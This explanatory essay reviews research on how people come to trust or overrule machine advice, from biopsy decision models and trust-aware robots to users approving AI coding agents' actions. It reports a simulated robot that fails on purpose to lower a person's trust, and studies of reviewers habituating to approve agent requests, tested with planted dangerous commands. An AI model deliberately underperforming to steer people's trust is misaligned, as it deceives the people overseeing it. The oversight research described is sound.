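People who match their responses to an alarm's accuracy have learned roughly how accurate it is. But De Véricourt and Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) that an operator may never learn whether a machine is better than they are. In their model, a doctor and a machine each judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor decides, and sees the correct answer only if they order it.

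Here is an example with invented numbers. The doctor knows that the machine is one of two kinds, but not which:

| | Patients with cancer flagged | Patients without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 10% |
| Doctor | 75% | 20% |
| Worse machine | 60% | 30% |

One patient in ten has cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems to be at least 10%. If the doctor's and the machine's errors are independent, the doctor's best rule depends on how likely they think the machine is to be the better kind. Above about 60%, they should follow the machine even when they disagree with it. Below about 38%, they should ignore it. In between, they should order a biopsy if either they suspect cancer or the machine flags it.

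After each biopsy, the doctor uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that the machine is the better kind. If the machine flagged a patient who has cancer, the doctor multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After a false alarm, the doctor multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third.

Suppose that the machine really is the better kind. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without, so half of its alarms are false. A doctor who starts out 90% sure that the machine is better, and follows it, might see this:

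| Flagged patient | Biopsy result | Odds that the machine is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | Cancer | 13.5 | 93% |
| 2 | No cancer | 4.5 | 82% |
| 3 | Cancer | 6.75 | 87% |
| 4 | No cancer | 2.25 | 69% |
| 5 | Cancer | 3.375 | 77% |
| 6 | No cancer | 1.125 | 53% |

After six alarms, the doctor no longer lets the machine decide alone, although it has performed exactly as a better machine should. Its main advantage is that it correctly clears more healthy patients, but the doctor does not biopsy those patients and so does not see that the machine was right about them.

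The doctor's confidence falls on average until it drops below 38%. Below that level, the doctor orders biopsies only for patients they suspect themselves. Some of these patients turn out to be healthy and the machine did not flag them. Each such result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Confidence then rises on average until the doctor starts using the machine's alarms again, after which it falls.

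De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough, which in the example means a cancer rate of up to about 23%. If the condition is common, a doctor with a worse machine may make the opposite mistake and become certain it is the better kind, because they see so many true alarms. In the example, this can happen when more than about 58% of patients have cancer. The conclusions also hold for a doctor who is somewhat biased against the machine.

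ESMT Berlin (2023), the researchers' business school, presents the result as an alternative explanation to algorithm aversion. An operator who doesn't dislike algorithms may still keep overruling a better machine because they see only some of the outcomes. Following up patients who had no biopsy would help a doctor in this position more than showing them studies about the psychology of trust.

The result depends on the questionable assumption that the doctor learns nothing from cases without a biopsy. The better machine in the example flags 18% of patients and the worse one 33%, so a doctor who knew how common cancer was could tell them apart by counting alarms. Each unflagged patient would then multiply the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.82/0.67, or about 1.2, which is more than enough to offset the false alarms. Real doctors may well neglect this evidence, since unflagged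 patients are easy to forget. But the doctor in the model weighs some evidence carefully and ignores the rest, and the model uses no data on actual decisions.

### Trust as a hidden state

In the biopsy model, the machine gives the same advice however much the doctor trusts it. An advisor that takes trust into account could choose its recommendations partly for their effect on later adherence. But it can't observe trust directly, so it has to infer it from what people do.

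In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a system for a robot that clears a table with a person's help. They used a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot reaches for a bottle, a fish can or a wine glass and moves it unless the person steps in and moves it themselves.

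The rewards depend on how fragile the object is:

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, trust determines *q*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with that object. The expected reward from leaving the robot alone is

x = q × (reward for success) + (1 − q) × (reward for failure),

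and the person leaves it alone with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For two values of q, this gives:

| Person's estimate (q) | Leaves the bottle to the robot | Leaves the can | Leaves the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust makes little difference for the bottle and a great deal for the glass. (The formula makes people act almost at random when little is at stake, which is why a trusting person steps in more often for a bottle than for a glass.)

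#### One update

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two kinds of people, with the estimates in the table, and that the robot starts with a 50% probability that its partner is the trusting kind. It reaches for a bottle, and the person does not step in. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is trusting rises to

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.62) = 53%.

The robot has learned very little, because most people would let it take a bottle. If it had reached for the glass and the person had not stepped in, the probability would have risen to 95%.

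The robot then picks up the bottle successfully, which can change the person's trust. If a success makes a distrustful person trusting with probability 0.4 (an invented figure), the probability that the person trusts the robot rises from 53% to 72%. Most of the increase comes from the success itself, and only a little from what the person's response showed about their trust.

#### Earning trust first

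This gives the robot a reason to begin with the bottles. Suppose there are three bottles and a glass, the robot never fails, and the person starts out distrustful. Using the same probabilities, and assuming that trust stays the same when the person steps in, the two orders compare as follows:

| Order | Chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot | Total expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Glass first | 5% | 2.07 |
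| Bottles first | 51% | 3.47 |

A planner that used a fixed adherence rate for each object would compute the same expected total for either order, and so would find no advantage in postponing the glass.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated the real probabilities from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each step. They then compared a robot that planned for trust with one that did not, using 201 more people online and 20 who worked with an actual robot. The robot that ignored trust went for the glass first, while the one that planned for trust left it until last. Online participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot planned for trust. With the actual robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%, but each group had only ten people.

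The experiments provide good evidence that starting with low-risk objects reduces interventions, but weaker evidence for the model of trust behind that order. Average trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups. The model with trust fitted people's decisions only slightly better than one without it, despite having an extra coefficient for each of the three objects. A much simpler rule, starting with whatever would do the least harm, would have produced the same order.

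#### Lowering trust on purpose

Trust can also be too high. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time, so the person should step in. The best policy for this robot starts with the can, to find out how trusting the person is. If the person does not step in, the robot deliberately fails to pick up the bottles, which lowers the person's trust before the robot reaches for the glass. This policy earned −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust.

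The result shows that more trust is not always better, even for the robot's own task. But designers should be reluctant to copy the robot's deliberate mistakes. The robot in the study could not speak, whereas an advisor with a screen could warn the operator that it is bad with glasses. An operator who discovered that an advisor made mistakes on purpose might also lose trust in ways the model does not include.

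### Advice that wears people out

The robot loses trust by failing, but an advisor that is always right can also lose its audience. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a user who pays less attention after receiving advice they did not need. The user's engagement, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that they follow the next recommendation. In their main simulations it changes as follows:

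- If the user was right and would have been right without the advice, engagement falls by 30%.
- If the advice prevented a mistake, or the user ignored it and made one, engagement moves 30% of the way towards 1.
- If there was no advice, engagement stays the same after a correct decision and moves 30% of the way towards 1 after a mistake.

Each unnecessary recommendation multiplies engagement by 0.7, so five in a row reduce full engagement to about 17%. The advisor cannot observe engagement, so it estimates engagement from whether the user's decisions are correct.

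In one simulated run, the user was always right in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the situation switched every 20 decisions. The best advisor gave no advice in familiar situations. Its user decided correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% for a user who always received advice and 77% for one who never did.

The advantage was smaller in a broader set of simulations with the same user, 86.6% compared with 83.6% for constant advice. This is probably because engagement recovers quickly in the model. A user who has stopped listening makes a few mistakes when the situation becomes unfamiliar, and these mistakes soon lead them to listen again. When the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to give advice every time.

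An advisor that incurs a fixed penalty for each recommendation, as described earlier, also holds back some advice, but someone has to set the penalty. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, the penalty comes from the loss of attention. They did not test the model on people, and they assume that the advice is never wrong and that users can tell whether they would have made the right decision on their own.

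In the health-prompt model of Pulick and colleagues, described earlier, the average effect of a prompt on the next day's engagement is

effect of being asked + (probability of complying) × (effect of complying).

Suppose that each prompt lowers a patient's engagement by 0.2 and complying raises it by 0.5. A prompt then raises engagement on average only if the patient's probability of complying is above 40%. The same prompt can therefore raise one patient's engagement and lower another's, so an app may do better to begin with requests that a reluctant patient is likely to accept.

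### When good advice looks unnecessary

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that tells construction workers when to take a break. In the model, a worker's trust equals the probability that the worker follows the next prompt. Health problems such as heat stress shrink by some factor if the worker takes the break and grow if the worker keeps working.

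The worker judges each prompt by how they feel afterwards. Their trust rises if they feel bad, because they conclude that the prompt was justified, and falls if they feel well, because they conclude that it was unnecessary. When there was no prompt, feeling bad lowers their trust and feeling well raises it.

One odd result is that workers trust the system less when its advice works. Suppose a worker's loss of health stands at 10 points, a break would halve it, carrying on would raise it by half, and the worker feels bad at 8 points or more. A worker who takes the break ends up at 5 points, feels well and trusts the system less. A worker who ignores the prompt ends up at 15 points, feels bad and trusts it more.

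Something like this may well happen with preventive advice, because people can't see the heatstroke they avoided. But the model assumes it, and all the workers are simulated. The system also observes their trust directly, which a real one could not. In the simulations, a planner that looked only two steps ahead tended not to send prompts to workers whose trust changed easily, because the breaks took up working time and brought little immediate benefit. A program that learned to plan further ahead gradually built up these workers' trust.

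### A theory of trust or a re-estimated rate

The models disagree about what happens to a person's willingness to follow after they have followed good advice:

| Model | Advice prevented a problem | Advice was unnecessary | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues | Rises | Rises | 222 people to fit the model, 221 to test the robot |
| Steyvers and Mayer | Rises | Falls | None |
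| Mollabagher and colleagues | Falls | Falls | None |
| Pulick and colleagues | Depends on the type of prompt, not on whether it helped | Same | 16 people, to choose realistic values |

An advisor with the wrong theory of how adherence changes could do worse than one with no theory. For example, it might send extra prompts early on to build trust when each successful prompt actually reduces trust.

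Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose not to include a theory of trust, largely for this reason. They also suspect that planning would become intractable in complex problems if the advice and the adherence rate kept changing in response to each other. They suggest continually re-estimating θ from recent decisions instead. Existing methods for changing environments assume that a rate either drifts slowly or stays constant for a while and then jumps.

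Re-estimating the adherence rate is sensible when the designer has little evidence about why adherence changes, because the estimate adjusts to a loss of trust whether the cause is a bad recommendation, a new manager or a story in the news. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet did not test this method against a model of trust. It also adjusts only after adherence has changed, so an advisor that relies on it cannot choose recommendations based on how they will affect trust. In the earlier example, such an advisor might well begin with the glass rather than the bottles.

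Simple tests on people could settle some of these disagreements. A designer could send unnecessary but harmless prompts to a random half of users and see whether those users follow fewer later prompts. Until someone has run such a test for the task at hand, a cautious designer might start with advice that is easy to accept, the one idea with experimental support, and re-estimate the adherence rate from there.

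### Approving the actions of AI coding agents

Some of the largest records of how users' approval changes with experience come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve its actions one at a time, though they could switch to automatic approval.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an Anthropic study of how users supervise AI agents. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

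Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. As users gain experience, they move from approving actions to vetoing them on the scale of automation described at the start. A rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped supervising.

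The figures don't show that experience changed anyone's trust, though. People who disliked the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the beginning. The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to change the default setting.

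Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one, whereas most commands are routine and deserve approval.

### Justified trust and inattention

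A rising approval rate can mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking. Suppose that a reviewer looks at 1,000 changes to a program:

| | Changes that are good | Good changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Overall approval rate | Faulty changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% | 40 |
| Later, if the agent improves | 95% | 95% | 20% | 91% | 10 |
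| Later, if the reviewer pays less attention | 80% | 98% | 64% | 91% | 128 |

The approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases, but faults fall by three quarters in one and more than triple in the other. An advisor that re-estimated θ from approvals alone would treat the two cases as the same change.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish the two. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects, mostly over a few months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

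Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The AI agents' changes did not get smaller, so they probably weren't much easier to review. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

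Yu and colleagues conclude that people were probably inspecting the code less carefully, since a reviewer with justified trust would keep checking as before. This is possible, but better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have less to comment on. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, more likely because the queue grew longer, though more careful reading could also explain it.

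Yu and colleagues also found that approval was related to a reviewer's experience rather than to the date, which would count against the idea that approval rose because the agents improved. However, every reviewer gains experience over time, so the two are hard to separate in the data. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and cannot rule out that the rise in approval was justified.

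#### Planting a dangerous command

In a more direct test described in Anthropic's announcement, a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text on the screen had changed. Since the request was known to be dangerous, any change in the response had to come from the testers.

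Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which means that approval of faulty requests, the measure used in the table, rose from about 83% to 95% within a single session. Better code can't explain this rise, so it is much stronger evidence of inattention than the code review record.

The exact figures may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, in which case part of the fall reflects differences between testers. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most manual approvals. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance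 did not decline during a session.

Less checking can still be reasonable when mistakes are rare and do little harm, as with the recruiters who relied more on a better algorithm. A user who inspected every harmless command would get little done. Less checking becomes a problem when the few bad requests could do serious harm, for example by deleting a company's database. A company can test whether users still notice such requests by occasionally inserting a fake one that does nothing if approved.
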